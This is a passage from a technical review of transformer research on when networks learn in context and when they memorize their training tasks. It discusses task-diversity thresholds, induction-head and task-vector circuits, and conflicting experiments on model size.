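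Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-block transformers on this case and many others. With few documents, the loss on both training and new topics fell towards that of the add-one rule. With more documents, the loss on training topics kept falling while the loss on new topics rose. Plotted against NT / (DK), the training-topic loss curves for different vocabularies and numbers of topics coincided. The loss on new topics first improved at the predicted number of documents, regardless of the number of topics.

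The theory is firmer for memorization than for ICL. The limit on learning the topics applies to any learner, but the estimate for ICL assumes that a transformer learns the add-one rule as efficiently as a method that fits only linear rules. Cagnetta and Christensen support this assumption with experiments but don't prove it.

### Is the loss of in-context learning inevitable?

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that ICL must disappear as the training set grows, unless a limit on the parameters or the training budget stops the network from memorizing. For a fixed list of topics, this follows from their theory, because a sufficiently large and well-trained network will find the memorizing solution when given enough documents.

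Their experiments don't test for transience in the usual sense, however, which is the loss of ICL within a single run. They trained separate networks on training sets of different sizes and stopped each one when its loss on fresh documents from the training topics was lowest. If a run draws new documents at every step, more training also means more data, so the loss of ICL during the run should resemble the loss of ICL across training set sizes. If the run repeats a small training set, the two may differ. The researchers leave changes in ICL during training for later work.

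The conclusion also depends on the number of topics staying fixed. If it grew in proportion to the number of documents, the ratio NT / (DK) would stop rising, and the network would stay at whatever mixture of the two solutions that ratio allows, even with unlimited documents. This is an inference from the formula, since Cagnetta and Christensen don't study a growing number of topics.

### An objection to the word "memorizing"

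Cagnetta and Christensen consider "memorizing" a misleading name for the solution that stores the topics. A network that uses it has learned the topics behind the training documents, not the documents themselves, and it predicts new documents on those topics better than the add-one rule does. They see this as generalization within the training distribution and call it specialization.

Describing the 512 topics in the example takes 15,872 probabilities, whether the training set has a thousand documents or a million. Storing the documents would take more space as the training set grew.

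The objection is weaker for labelled items. Nguyen and Reddy assigned every label at random, so there is no general pattern to learn, and a network that answers without using the prompt has to memorize each label separately. "Specialization" therefore fits the memorizing solution, but not in-weights learning (IWL).

### Generalizing as an unfinished form of memorizing

Nguyen and Reddy attribute the change from generalizing to memorizing to competition between two parts of a network. Turnbull and Simon treat the generalizing solution as an early stage in learning the memorizing one, so their explanation does not require separate parts.

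The order of the stages depends on statistics of the training tasks. The first terms of the memorizing solution depend only on the tasks' average and spread. Later terms depend on finer features, such as skewness (whether the tasks lean to one side) and kurtosis (how common extreme values are compared with a Gaussian distribution). Ridge regression assumes that tasks follow a Gaussian distribution, which is fully described by its average and spread, so it doesn't use the finer features. In a finite random sample of tasks, these features reflect which tasks were drawn, so fitting them ties the network to that sample.

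Turnbull and Simon derived this order for kernel regression. With five-dimensional tasks and seven examples per prompt, the early stage should need on the order of 600 training prompts. Their predicted curves extend to 10¹² prompts, but their kernel experiments reached only about 50,000, too few to see the network memorize.

They also trained random-feature networks, in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the output weights are trained. With eight tasks in four dimensions, the error on new tasks was lowest after very roughly a million prompts and began to rise after about ten million, as the network learned the finer features.

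Another run shows that the number of tasks may matter little. Turnbull and Simon trained a network on only four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron centered on zero. The network generalized almost perfectly to new tasks and showed no sign of memorizing after about 800 million prompts. A lack of storage can't explain this, because the four tasks contain only 12 numbers and the network had 65,536 trainable weights. This was a single run, and the researchers still expect the network to memorize with unlimited data.

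The generalizing stage differs from ridge regression. On average, the early terms recover a fraction L / (L + d + 1) of a new task, where L is the number of examples in the prompt and d is the number of dimensions. This is 96% for 96 examples in three dimensions but only 64% for 16 examples in eight. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that transformers and other networks that learn their own features also learn another useful term early, which would raise the 64% to about 85%.

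### Removing kurtosis with the number of tasks fixed

For transformers, the most direct evidence comes from Turnbull and Simon's runs on sets of 256 regression tasks, in which the fourth-order statistic they adjusted was the kurtosis. The tasks had eight dimensions, and every set had an average of zero and the same spread in all directions. Each transformer had an embedding width of 256 and trained for 300,000 steps:

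| Set of tasks | Overall size of the kurtosis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random draws | 5.2 to 5.7 | Generalized, then memorized |
| Kurtosis reduced to 30% of its starting value | 2.39 | Generalized for longer before memorizing |
| Kurtosis removed | 0.002 or less | Generalized throughout |

The comparison with the ordinary set doesn't fully isolate the effect of kurtosis. In the other two sets, every task had a partner with all its signs reversed, which also removed the skewness. The sets with reduced and removed kurtosis were both symmetric, so comparing them avoids this problem, and the delay still appears.

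The pairing is also evidence against a storage explanation. Only 128 of the tasks were independent, and a network could have stored those and reversed the signs when needed. These transformers memorized later than the one trained on ordinary tasks, or not at all, whereas they should have memorized sooner if the amount to store had decided the timing.

It isn't clear how to make a similar adjustment outside regression, because labelled characters or facts have no obvious equivalent to the kurtosis of a set of vectors.

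### The cost of learning each strategy

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, propose a measure that applies to different kinds of task. For each strategy, they take the total loss that builds up over training when only that strategy can work. This total is low if a network learns the strategy quickly. They expect a network to adopt the strategy with the lower total first, even if the other is better in the long run.

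They used the same kind of transformer for two tasks, with four layers and an embedding width of 128:

- Characters: each of the 1,623 Omniglot characters has a label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labelled images, one of which has the same character as the query.
- Sine waves: the prompt gives ten points on a wave, and the transformer predicts another point on it.

For the characters, ICL was easier because the transformer only had to match two images, while IWL required storing 1,623 labels. For the sine waves, IWL was easier because one wave is simple to store, while fitting a new wave to ten points is hard.

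The transformer started with whichever strategy was easier to learn. With fixed labels, it first used the prompt to classify characters and gradually switched to labels stored in its weights. When the sine wave changed slowly from step to step, it first relied on its weights and later learned to use the prompt. Reliance on the weights can therefore also be transient, the reverse of what Singh and colleagues observed.

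To test whether cost caused the order, Ku and colleagues reduced the vocabulary of characters from 1,623 to 100. Seeing each of n characters at least once takes about n × ln n prompts, or roughly 12,000 for the full set and 460 for the small one. On a scale from 0 (only the weights) to 1 (only the prompt), the transformer trained with 100 characters started below 0.2 and later switched to the prompt. With all 1,623 characters, it relied more on the prompt than on its weights from early on. Ku and colleagues say the smaller vocabulary reduced the cost of IWL below that of ICL, but they report costs only for the full set.

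The transformer's later return to using the prompt probably has a different cause. In this experiment, each label had a 0.05% chance of changing at every step. A label stored and never updated would be correct only about 68% of the time after 1,000 steps, whereas labels in the prompt were always 95% reliable. The learning rate also declined during training, which would have made stored labels harder to update. The difficulty of learning each strategy can explain which came first, but which one lasted depended more on how reliable its source of information was.

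Prompt reliability also had a clear effect in the other experiments. The transformer relied on the prompt when labels changed often and the prompt was reliable, and on its weights when labels were fixed and the prompt was unreliable. With fixed labels and a perfectly reliable prompt, it still relied more on the prompt at the end of training. Ku and colleagues suggest that storing the labels was too demanding, but their runs lasted only 50,000 steps, a thousandth of the length of Singh and colleagues' longest runs, so ICL might have faded later.

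### What a larger network would change

None of these experiments compared how long ICL lasts in networks of different sizes trained on the same data, so any prediction about a larger network is an inference from the theories.

In the race Nguyen and Reddy describe, the outcome depends on which part of the network becomes faster. Song and Ye found that larger transformers memorize random answers in fewer passes through the data. Suppose a larger MLP halves the memorization time for every number of items. The threshold for ICL would then rise from 10,000 items to about 27,000, so a dataset of 20,000 items would produce memorization instead of ICL. If a larger attention layer also halved the time needed for ICL, the threshold would not change. Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the feed-forward layers and found more memorization, which resembles the first case.

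Cagnetta and Christensen's formulas for sample size have no term for network size. A very small network might be unable to store the topics and so keep the generalizing solution, and enlarging it would remove that limit. But once a network learns the topics about as efficiently as any learner could, adding parameters can't make it memorize them from much less data.

Their own transformers were probably already past that point. They chose the embedding width, learning rate and length of training separately for each dataset so that size would not limit the network, and datasets with more topics needed wider networks. Even the smallest transformers had about 50,000 parameters, which at two bits per parameter is about six bits for each of the 15,872 probabilities in the example.

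Turnbull and Simon's theory implies that even an infinitely wide network can generalize before it memorizes. The kind of kernel regression they studied does this, and it corresponds to an infinitely wide two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed. The number of training prompts determines how far it moves from generalizing toward memorizing. A larger transformer would memorize earlier only if it needed fewer prompts or steps to fit the finer features of the task set.

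On this view, model size alone can't determine whether a transformer first learns to memorize or to learn in context, because transformers of the same size learned these strategies in opposite orders on characters and sine waves. A larger network could accumulate less loss while learning either strategy. Researchers could measure this directly by training networks of several sizes on data that allow only one strategy and comparing the accumulated losses.

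Learning speed alone does not easily explain the results of a similar comparison that Singh and colleagues ran in 2023. Greater embedding width improved only in-weights learning, yet in-context learning lasted longer in the wider models. Speed could still explain this if the hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning, since nobody has measured how quickly transformers of different widths learn that strategy.

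## Whether storage limits or learning speed set the boundary

Storage limits and learning speed can both set boundaries in the same network. Gibson and colleagues tested the two explanations in a two-layer transformer and found two thresholds. With fewer than about 94 training tasks, the transformer memorized from early on because memorizing was quicker to learn. They estimate that with more than about 7,000 tasks it would never memorize, probably because it cannot encode that many. Between these thresholds, it generalized first and memorized later, a pattern called transience.

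### The task and four strategies

Each task is a Markov chain with ten states, defined by a table that gives the probability of each next state given the current one. The researchers drew K chains for training, and the transformer had to predict each next state in sequences of up to 256 states. The transformer had an embedding width of 64 and two blocks, each with one attention head and a feed-forward layer.

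A network can generalize or memorize in this task, and it can do either by looking at single states or at pairs of neighbouring states:

| | Single states | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | Predicts the states that have been common so far | Predicts the states that have followed the current state so far |
| Memorizing | Identifies the stored chain from how common each state is | Identifies the stored chain from which states follow which |

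The pair-based strategies are the full generalizing and memorizing solutions. The single-state strategies are cruder versions that are easier to learn.

The full generalizing solution is the add-one rule, applied separately to each current state. If the current state has occurred n times before and a particular state followed it m times, the rule gives that next state a probability of (m + 1) / (n + 10). For example, if the current state has occurred 26 times and state 4 followed it 8 times, the probability of state 4 is 9/36, or 0.25.

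In a sequence of 256 states, each state occurs only about 26 times, which is little evidence for estimating ten probabilities. With 128 chains, the memorizing solution comes close to its best possible loss after about 100 states, while the generalizing solution needs about 10,000 to do as well. Memorizing therefore always gives a lower loss than generalizing during training, if the transformer can manage it.

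### Four phases of training

Whatever the number of chains, the transformer first learned to predict the common states. What came next depended on K:

- Below about 94 chains, it started to identify chains from single states and then gradually from pairs. It never did well on new chains.
- Above about 94 chains, its loss dropped abruptly to that of the full generalizing solution. This happened after about the same number of training steps whatever the number of chains.
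- With K above 94 but well below 7,000, the loss later fell further as the transformer memorized its training chains, and its predictions for new chains got worse.

The attention patterns changed at the same points. While the transformer used single states, its first attention layer attended evenly to the whole sequence. When it began to use pairs, that layer concentrated on the previous state. The second attention layer then attended to particular positions if the transformer was generalizing and averaged over the whole sequence if it was memorizing.

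### The circuit for generalizing

To find out how the transformer carried out each strategy, Gibson and colleagues took one connection between layers at a time, replaced the vector it carried with that vector's average over many sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. The connections with large effects formed a different circuit for each strategy.

The full generalizing solution uses an induction head, a circuit of two attention layers that researchers had already found in language models. Suppose the transformer has to predict what follows the last A in the sequence A C B A C D A B A.

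1. The first attention layer adds to each position a copy of the state before it. The first C, for example, now carries the information that it came after A.
2. At the last A, the second attention layer looks for positions that came after an A. It finds C, C and B.
3. It averages what it finds, which gives C a share of two thirds and B a share of one third. The second feed-forward layer and the output layer turn these shares into a prediction.

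None of these steps uses a stored chain, so the circuit works equally well on new chains. In the trained transformer, the first feed-forward layer also recoded each pair before the matching step, though an induction head can work without this recoding.

### The circuit for memorizing

The circuit for the full memorizing solution starts in the same way but uses the second attention layer differently:

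1. The first attention layer adds the previous state to each position.
2. The first feed-forward layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector.
3. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The result is a task vector, a compact description of which chain produced the sequence.
4. The second feed-forward layer decodes the task vector. It combines it with the current state and returns the stored probabilities for the next one.

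In symbols, where λ is the encoder and ψ the decoder:

task vector = (1/n) × Σᵢ λ(previous stateᵢ, stateᵢ)

prediction = ψ(current state, task vector)

The transformer needs the encoder because averaging the current and previous states separately would lose information about which pairs occur. For example, AABBAABB… and ABABABAB… contain equal numbers of A and B, so their separate averages would be identical, even though AA and BB never occur in the second sequence. The encoder gives each pair its own vector, so the average of these vectors differs between the two sequences.

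The researchers confirmed the role of the task vector by swapping it between sequences. They took the vector the transformer had computed from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the transformer read a sequence from another chain. The transformer then predicted from the first chain's probabilities, using the current state of the second sequence. During training, the information the vector carried about the chain's identity also rose towards its maximum of log₂ K bits for K chains (5 bits for 32 chains).

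In a further test, a simple linear decoder recovered the chain's identity from the vector better than one would expect if the transformer had built the vector to record pair frequencies. This fits the poor results on new chains, because a vector that identifies stored chains has no suitable value for a new one.

The evidence for this circuit is strongest at 32 chains. At 64 and 128 chains, the traced connections alone reproduced the transformer's behaviour poorly, and restoring more connections improved the match only gradually. Swapping the task vector still worked in both cases. The circuit's general design therefore seems to hold, but its details are less certain where the transformer generalizes before it memorizes.

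### The threshold at 94 chains

The lower threshold comes from a race like the one in Nguyen and Reddy's rate model. Gibson and colleagues treat the prediction as a mixture of two circuits:

prediction = θ × (prediction of circuit a) + (1 − θ) × (prediction of circuit b)

Training raises θ, circuit a's share of the mixture, when circuit a predicts better and lowers it when circuit b does. Each circuit learns in proportion to its share, so if θ is 0.9, circuit b receives a tenth of the training signal it would get alone. A small early lead can therefore grow until the other circuit hardly develops, even if that circuit would eventually have predicted better.

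Adding chains slows memorization but doesn't change how long the transformer takes to generalize, so with enough chains it generalizes first. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the random starting weights. In 64 runs with 94 chains that differed only in those weights, some runs generalized early and the rest still had not after 50,000 steps.

Two interventions changed the speed of one competitor at a time:

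- Slower generalizing: the researchers cut the training signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing how the transformer computed its predictions. The threshold roughly doubled.
- Faster memorizing: they gave the second feed-forward layer a learned vector that identified the true chain. The threshold rose about tenfold.

They also checked that each intervention had little effect on the process it didn't target. Both results fit the explanation that memorization and in-context learning are in a race, since each change gave memorization a relative advantage and allowed it to win with more chains.

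The slower-generalizing run provides clearer evidence because it didn't change the architecture. The chain labels added 64 trainable parameters per chain and performed part of the memorizer's function, so they changed more than learning speed.

A storage limit can't explain the lower threshold, because the same transformer later memorizes far more than 94 chains. A rough calculation supports this. The transformer has about 91,000 parameters, which could hold about 183,000 bits at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so with 94 chains there are about 22 bits for each probability, which is more than enough.

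Learning speed may not be the only factor, however. As the number of chains (K) grows, single states identify the right chain less reliably. The loss of the cruder memorizing strategy, which relies on single states, therefore rises with K and eventually exceeds that of the full generalizing solution. The transformer might memorize less at large K partly because the easiest form of memorization no longer works well.

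### Why generalizing starts suddenly

To explain the abrupt drop in loss, Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a much simpler network without feed-forward layers. Two numbers dominate its training. δ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β how strongly the second layer looks for matches. An induction head needs both to be large. At the start, they grow at these rates:

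dβ/dt ≈ I × H / (3N)

dδ/dt ≈ F / (3N)

N is the sequence length and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is close to log N. I and F are positive constants that depend on how the researchers draw the chains. For ten states, F is about 0.08. Both numbers rise slowly for a long time with little effect on the loss. Once they are large enough, matching begins to work and the loss falls steeply.

The time to generalize should therefore grow roughly as N / log N, where N is the sequence length. Lengthening the sequences from 256 to 1,024 states would make generalization take about 3.2 times as long. Simulations of the reduced network and of a transformer with a similar training setup agreed with this rule.

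The next state is slightly more likely to be the one before the current state, and the constant F comes from this weak statistical clue. Removing the clue from the data made δ grow with the square of time, as the theory predicts, instead of in proportion to it.

The theory assumes an unlimited number of chains, so the evidence that the time is independent of K comes from the experiments. The time rule also didn't fully hold with the optimizer and position encoding that the main transformer used.

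### The threshold near 7,000 chains

Nobody can observe directly that a transformer will never memorize, because its loss may still be falling when the run ends. Gibson and colleagues therefore estimated the upper threshold from the length of the generalizing period. They measured the time from the sudden drop in loss until the training loss fell below that of the generalizing solution, which is impossible without memorizing. This time followed the formula

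time to memorization ∝ 1 / (K₂* − K)²

with K₂* at about 7,000. As the number of chains approaches K₂*, the time grows without limit.

For example, compare 3,500 chains with 6,300:

- At 3,500 chains, K₂* − K is 3,500.
- At 6,300 chains, K₂* − K is 700, which is a fifth as much.
- The time to memorization is therefore 5² = 25 times as long at 6,300 chains.

The number of chains has less than doubled. At low diversity, the same formula predicts that 1,024 chains take only about a third longer to memorize than 128. The estimate of K₂* therefore depends heavily on the runs with the most chains, where memorization is slowest and hardest to observe.

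A second estimate used the share of chains that the transformer had memorized. A chain counted as memorized if the transformer's loss on it was at least 0.001 nats lower than that of the generalizing solution. From about 256 chains upwards, the transformer memorized only some of them, and a straight line through the results reached zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree only that the limit is in the thousands. At 6,300 chains, the first predicts slow memorization and the second predicts none.

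Storage limits are a plausible cause at this scale. By the same rough calculation, the transformer has about 8 bits for each probability at 256 chains, where memorization becomes incomplete, and only 0.3 bits at 7,000 chains.

### Which part of the circuit runs out

To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal model of the memorizing circuit. It has no attention layers. The encoder receives each pair of neighbouring states directly, the model averages the encoded pairs into a task vector, and the decoder receives this vector with the current state. The model can't form an induction head, so the researchers could enlarge one part at a time and find the number of chains beyond which it no longer did better than the generalizing solution:

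- Task vector: the limit grew roughly exponentially with the vector's length up to 100 numbers, and somewhat faster above about 60.
- Decoder: with one hidden layer instead of two, the limit fell about tenfold, from between 1,000 and 10,000 chains to about 100.
- Encoder: a second hidden layer made almost no difference.

Recognizing the pairs is apparently easy, but it is hard to fit the identity of a chain into a short vector and then retrieve the right probabilities. In the full transformer, the task vector passes through the residual stream, and the second feed-forward layer retrieves the probabilities. Enlarging either the residual stream or that layer should therefore let the transformer memorize more chains.

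The minimal model is more useful for identifying which parts matter than for predicting the actual limit. The full transformer's decoder has one hidden layer, and at that depth the minimal model reached only about 100 chains, far below 7,000. Trials also stopped after at most 400,000 steps, so the test would underestimate the capacity of a decoder that learned slowly. The measured limit may therefore partly reflect learning speed.

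A long enough task vector also makes the circuit generalize. Ten states can form 100 pairs, so a vector of about 100 numbers can record how often each pair has occurred. A capable decoder can use these counts to work out the probabilities for any chain, including a new one, without an induction head. When the researchers trained the minimal model on very many chains with such a vector, its loss on new chains approached that of the generalizing solution.

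The same result appeared in a full transformer whose second attention layer was forced to average evenly. All four phases appeared once the embedding width exceeded 100. A wider residual stream can therefore help with both solutions by giving the task vector room to identify more stored chains or to describe a new one in full.

### The missing test in a larger transformer

The evidence linking size to the upper threshold comes mainly from the minimal model. Gibson and colleagues also trained full transformers with other architectures, and all four phases appeared in each except a one-layer model, which could not use pairs. But they show these runs only up to 100,000 steps, a tenth as long as the main runs, and do not report how K₂* changes with the size of the transformer. The runs with even averaging varied the embedding width but removed the induction head, so they don't show this either.

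Either a higher storage limit or faster memorization could explain the effect of feed-forward width that Wurgaft and colleagues found. Separating the two explanations would require measuring both thresholds in transformers of several sizes, trained long enough to distinguish slow memorization from no memorization.

Longer training would also test whether an upper threshold exists. The log-odds formula from Wurgaft and colleagues has no such threshold if memorizing lowers the loss at all, whereas the estimate of 7,000 chains implies that memorization time becomes infinite. Over the range that researchers can feasibly train, a very steep curve may look much the same as one that goes to infinity.

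Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, provide some support for a real storage limit. Gibson and colleagues cite recent work in which these models generalize early in training and memorize later, at a time that depends on the size of the dataset. In that work, the models don't memorize at all if the dataset is larger than a threshold that depends on the model.

### A network that can't store a list of tasks

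Some networks have a task-diversity threshold even though they can't represent the memorizing solution. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analysed one of them on linear regression. It has a single attention layer without feed-forward layers, and it leaves out the step that turns attention scores into shares adding up to 100%. With a further simplification, its estimate of the hidden vector w becomes

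estimate of w = A × (average of yⱼxⱼ) + b × (average of yⱼ²)

The averages are over the examples in the prompt. For tasks with d dimensions, A is a d × d matrix and b is a vector of d numbers. A and b contain all the trainable weights.

No choice of A and b lets this formula represent the memorizing solution, whose answer approaches the nearest stored value as the prompt gets longer. For example, suppose tasks are one-dimensional and the only stored values are 1 and −1. If a new task has the value 0.3, the memorizing solution's answer after a long prompt is almost exactly 1. Linear attention multiplies the average of yⱼxⱼ by a fixed number, so its answer stays close to 0.3.

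Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as memorizing when it has few training tasks. They compare its error on new tasks with its error on training tasks. With very long prompts and a great many of them in training, the difference is

gap = (1 − k/d) × [1 + c × ρ / (1 + ρ)] for k < d, and 0 for k > d

k is the number of training tasks, ρ is the noise variance, and c depends on the ratio of training prompts to prompt length. With little noise, the term in square brackets is close to 1, so in 100 dimensions the gap is about 0.5 with 50 tasks, 0.1 with 90, and zero with more than 100.

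The likely reason is that 50 vectors cover at most 50 of the 100 directions, so on average half of a new vector lies in directions the network has never had to estimate. This failure is different from choosing the nearest task on a stored list.

Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, confirm that the number of directions in which tasks vary sets the threshold. In one of their examples, the tasks have 80 dimensions but vary in only 40 of them. The threshold falls from 80 tasks to 40, although the network still has 6,480 weights. If storage were the limit, the threshold would have risen, because each task now takes only 40 numbers to describe and the network could store more of them.

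Learning speed doesn't set this threshold either, because Lu and colleagues calculate the best weights directly, and their result doesn't depend on training time. Once the tasks cover every direction, those weights also work on new tasks, and there is no separate memorizing solution that further training could reach. This network therefore can't show transience in the sense of a memorizing solution replacing the generalizing one. An experimenter also can't enlarge the network for a given task, since d fixes the number of weights.

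In eight dimensions, the threshold is 8 tasks for linear attention and roughly 2,000 times as high for the base transformer that Raventós and colleagues tested. They measured the threshold differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But their transformer can represent the memorizing solution, and it takes far more tasks to keep the model from moving towards that solution.

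## Why experiments on model size disagree

Singh and colleagues found that increasing embedding width slowed the loss of in-context learning (ICL), while Wurgaft and colleagues found that increasing feed-forward width sped up memorization. The fact that they enlarged different parts of the transformer cannot fully explain this conflict, because Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) enlarged each part separately in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, and both changes favoured memorization. There must be at least one other cause, such as the data, the test or the length of training.

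### Markov chains: opposite results from one change

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the kind of Markov chains that Gibson and colleagues later used. Each chain had ten states, and the number of training chains ranged from 4 to 2,048. The smallest number of chains at which the generalizing solution appeared during training was 64 for an embedding width of 64 and 1,024 for a width of 256.

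Every transformer in this comparison had the same computing budget, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Making the embedding four times as wide gives the blocks about 16 times as many parameters, so the wider transformer could train for only about a sixteenth as many steps, roughly 6,700 instead of 108,000.

When the researchers instead trained every transformer for 10,000 steps, the larger ones did better on new chains. They attributed this to larger transformers learning more from each step. They think the same effect explains why Kirsch and colleagues found that only large transformers generalized.

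Park and colleagues also changed only the feed-forward width, keeping the embedding width at 64. With 16 hidden units instead of the usual 256, the generalizing solution appeared with only 32 chains. With 1,024 hidden units, it never appeared with 64 chains. Changing the number of attention heads to one or 16 made little difference.

### Regression: an effect that levels off

Raventós and colleagues increased the width and depth of their regression transformers separately. Widening the small transformer's embedding raised its task-diversity threshold, and so did adding layers. Either change could therefore have contributed to the eightfold gap between the small and base transformers. Widening the base transformer's embedding had no effect on its threshold, and the researchers suggest that capacity matters only up to a point.

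The same study tested whether a transformer generalizes because it stores its tasks imprecisely. It compared the transformer with a version of the memorizing solution that blurs each stored task into a small cloud of similar ones, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. From 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks onwards, the transformer still did better on new tasks than this blurred memorizer, so imprecise storage alone doesn't explain its performance.

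### Modular arithmetic: too shallow or too deep

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) varied the depth of transformers while keeping the embedding width at 512 and the training at 200,000 steps. Each task is a rule z = ax + by mod 29, where "mod 29" means the remainder after dividing by 29. The prompt gives up to 32 examples of x, y and z, but not the values of a and b. There are 29², or 841, such tasks. The researchers trained the models on some of these tasks and tested them on the rest.

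A transformer needed at least two blocks to solve new tasks. With 256 training tasks, the results depended on depth:

- Two blocks: the transformer failed on new tasks, although it could solve some when trained on 512.
- Four blocks: it could still solve new tasks at the end of training. With fewer tasks or fewer distinct inputs, this ability could fade.
- Six blocks: it learned to solve new tasks, then lost the ability as it memorized the training tasks. With 512 training tasks, it kept the ability.

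The two-block transformer also used a weaker method. Suppose the hidden rule is z = 3x + 5y mod 29, and the prompt shows that (2, 1) gives 11.

- Ratio matching: the query (4, 2) is twice the example, so the answer is 2 × 11 = 22.
- Modular regression: the query (3, 4) is not a multiple of (2, 1). If the prompt also shows that (1, 3) gives 18, adding the two examples gives 11 + 18 = 29, so the answer is 0.

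The two-block transformer used only ratio matching, while the four-block one also learned modular regression. Ratio matching can answer only about 29% of queries with ten random examples, but modular regression can usually answer all of them with two examples. Extra depth therefore improved the transformer's use of its prompt before it made memorization more likely.

### Arithmetic without worked examples

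Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained character-level transformers on 196 single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5. Three had one layer, with embedding widths of 14, 28 and 56, and a fourth had six layers and a width of 384.

Only the smallest transformer Barron and White trained, with about 1,460 parameters, solved the four problems missing from the training data. On a separate task of memorizing 50 capital cities, it recalled only 8.2%, while the larger transformers recalled all of them. When Barron and White trained on both tasks together, no transformer solved the missing problems.

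The prompts contained no worked examples, so these results are about rules the models learned in their weights and are only indirect evidence about ICL. The generalization was also narrow. On new problems with numbers up to 19, the smallest transformer got no additions right and less than 5% of subtractions. Barron and White chose its width as the smallest that could learn the task, and they report each transformer's best score during training rather than its final one.

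A lack of storage may not explain the result either. Each answer is one of 19 numbers, so 196 answers contain at most about 830 bits. At two bits per parameter, the smallest transformer could hold about 2,900 bits. But that rate comes from much larger transformers and may not apply to such a small one.

### The size experiments side by side

| Experiment | What grew | What stayed fixed | Measure | Balance moved toward |
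|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Embedding width | 12 layers | Accuracy on relabelled characters during a run | ICL |
| Singh and colleagues | Depth | Embedding width of 64 | Accuracy on relabelled characters during a run | No consistent direction |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Feed-forward width, 32 to 512 | Embedding width of 64 | Closeness to each solution | Memorization |
| Park and colleagues | Embedding width, 32 to 256 | Two layers, computing budget | Chains needed for the generalizing solution | Memorization |
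| Park and colleagues | Embedding width | 10,000 steps | Error on new chains | Generalization |
| Park and colleagues | Feed-forward width, 16 to 1,024 | Embedding width of 64 | Chains needed for the generalizing solution | Memorization |
| Raventós and colleagues, small transformer | Embedding width or depth | Other settings | Task-diversity threshold | Memorization |
| Raventós and colleagues, base transformer | Embedding width | Eight layers | Task-diversity threshold | No change |
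| He and colleagues, 256 tasks | Depth, two to four blocks | Embedding width of 512, 200,000 steps | Accuracy on new tasks | Generalization |
| He and colleagues, 256 tasks | Depth, four to six blocks | Embedding width of 512, 200,000 steps | Accuracy on new tasks | Memorization |
| Barron and White | Embedding width, 14 to 56 | One layer, one attention head | Four missing problems, no worked examples | Memorization |

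In most of these experiments, widening the embedding also enlarged the attention and feed-forward layers.

### Which part of the network grew

The results from Park and colleagues count against this explanation, since widening either part favoured memorization. The number of parameters in the blocks fits their results better. Relative to the baseline, which needed 64 chains to generalize:

- With 16 feed-forward units, the blocks have 0.375 times as many parameters, and 32 chains are enough.
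- With 1,024 feed-forward units, they have three times as many parameters, and 64 chains are too few.
- With an embedding width of 256, they have 16 times as many parameters, and it takes 1,024 chains.

The required number of chains rises roughly in line with the number of parameters, regardless of where those parameters are in the model. The match is only approximate because the researchers doubled the number of chains at each step. The pattern also can't hold at every model size if the regression threshold levels off.

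In the image experiments, the effect of size may still depend on whether the transformer or the image encoder grew. Singh and colleagues apparently kept the encoder the same size when they widened the transformer. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the encoder instead, ICL almost disappeared. Widening only the transformer may therefore have added capacity for ICL without making individual characters much easier to recognize. This is a conjecture, because the runs with a larger encoder were too short to show how fast ICL fades.

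### Stored items and stored tasks

The transformers in the image experiments stored labels for characters, while those trained on chains, regression or modular arithmetic stored whole tasks. This difference affects how much memorization interferes with a new case. A new chain always resembles some stored chains more than others, so a memorizing network can make a confident but wrong prediction.

In experiments with characters, the usual ICL test hides much of this interference. Singh and colleagues randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to familiar characters and counted only those two answers, so the test doesn't measure any tendency to answer with the stored label. A wide transformer could therefore pass the test even if it were very good at recalling stored labels.

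The wider transformers in the 2023 image experiments did better on both the ICL test and the in-weights learning (IWL) test. The relative distance that Wurgaft and colleagues used can't show improvement on both tests, because it places each network at a single point between memorizing and generalizing. So the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

Whether ICL appears stable can depend on the test. In a short run by Singh and colleagues with 12,800 characters, ICL appeared stable on the usual test but was already declining on the swapped-label test, where the stored label is one of the two labels in the prompt.

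This explanation is the most promising, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has reported the swapped-label test for transformers of different widths. Stored items also can't fully explain the disagreement. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers in three settings, one of which was the classification of labelled items, and they still conclude that wider feed-forward layers favour memorization.

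### Speed of decline and final state

The slower decline in ICL that Singh and colleagues observed in wider transformers is compatible with the higher task-diversity threshold of wider transformers in regression. The threshold indicates which way further training moves a transformer but not how fast, so a wide transformer could lose ICL slowly and still end up memorizing.

The difference in speed doesn't resolve the conflict with Wurgaft and colleagues, because they also followed the transformers during training and found the opposite effect, with wider transformers moving to memorization sooner.

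Slow decline also doesn't seem enough to explain the regression results. Raventós and colleagues measured when the small transformer came closest to ridge regression before turning toward memorization. Up to about 2¹⁰ (1,024) tasks, this time grew in proportion to the number of tasks raised to the power 0.47, so doubling the tasks delayed the turn by about 39%. With more tasks, the transformer kept approaching ridge regression for the full 2 million steps, longer than the formula predicts. Memorization could still begin after that, but a gradual delay doesn't explain the sudden change.

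### Equal steps and equal compute

Park and colleagues show that a result can reverse depending on whether networks are compared at equal training steps or equal compute. Each comparison has a drawback. At equal steps, a small network may not have had time to learn the generalizing solution, while at equal compute it sees many more training sequences than a large one.

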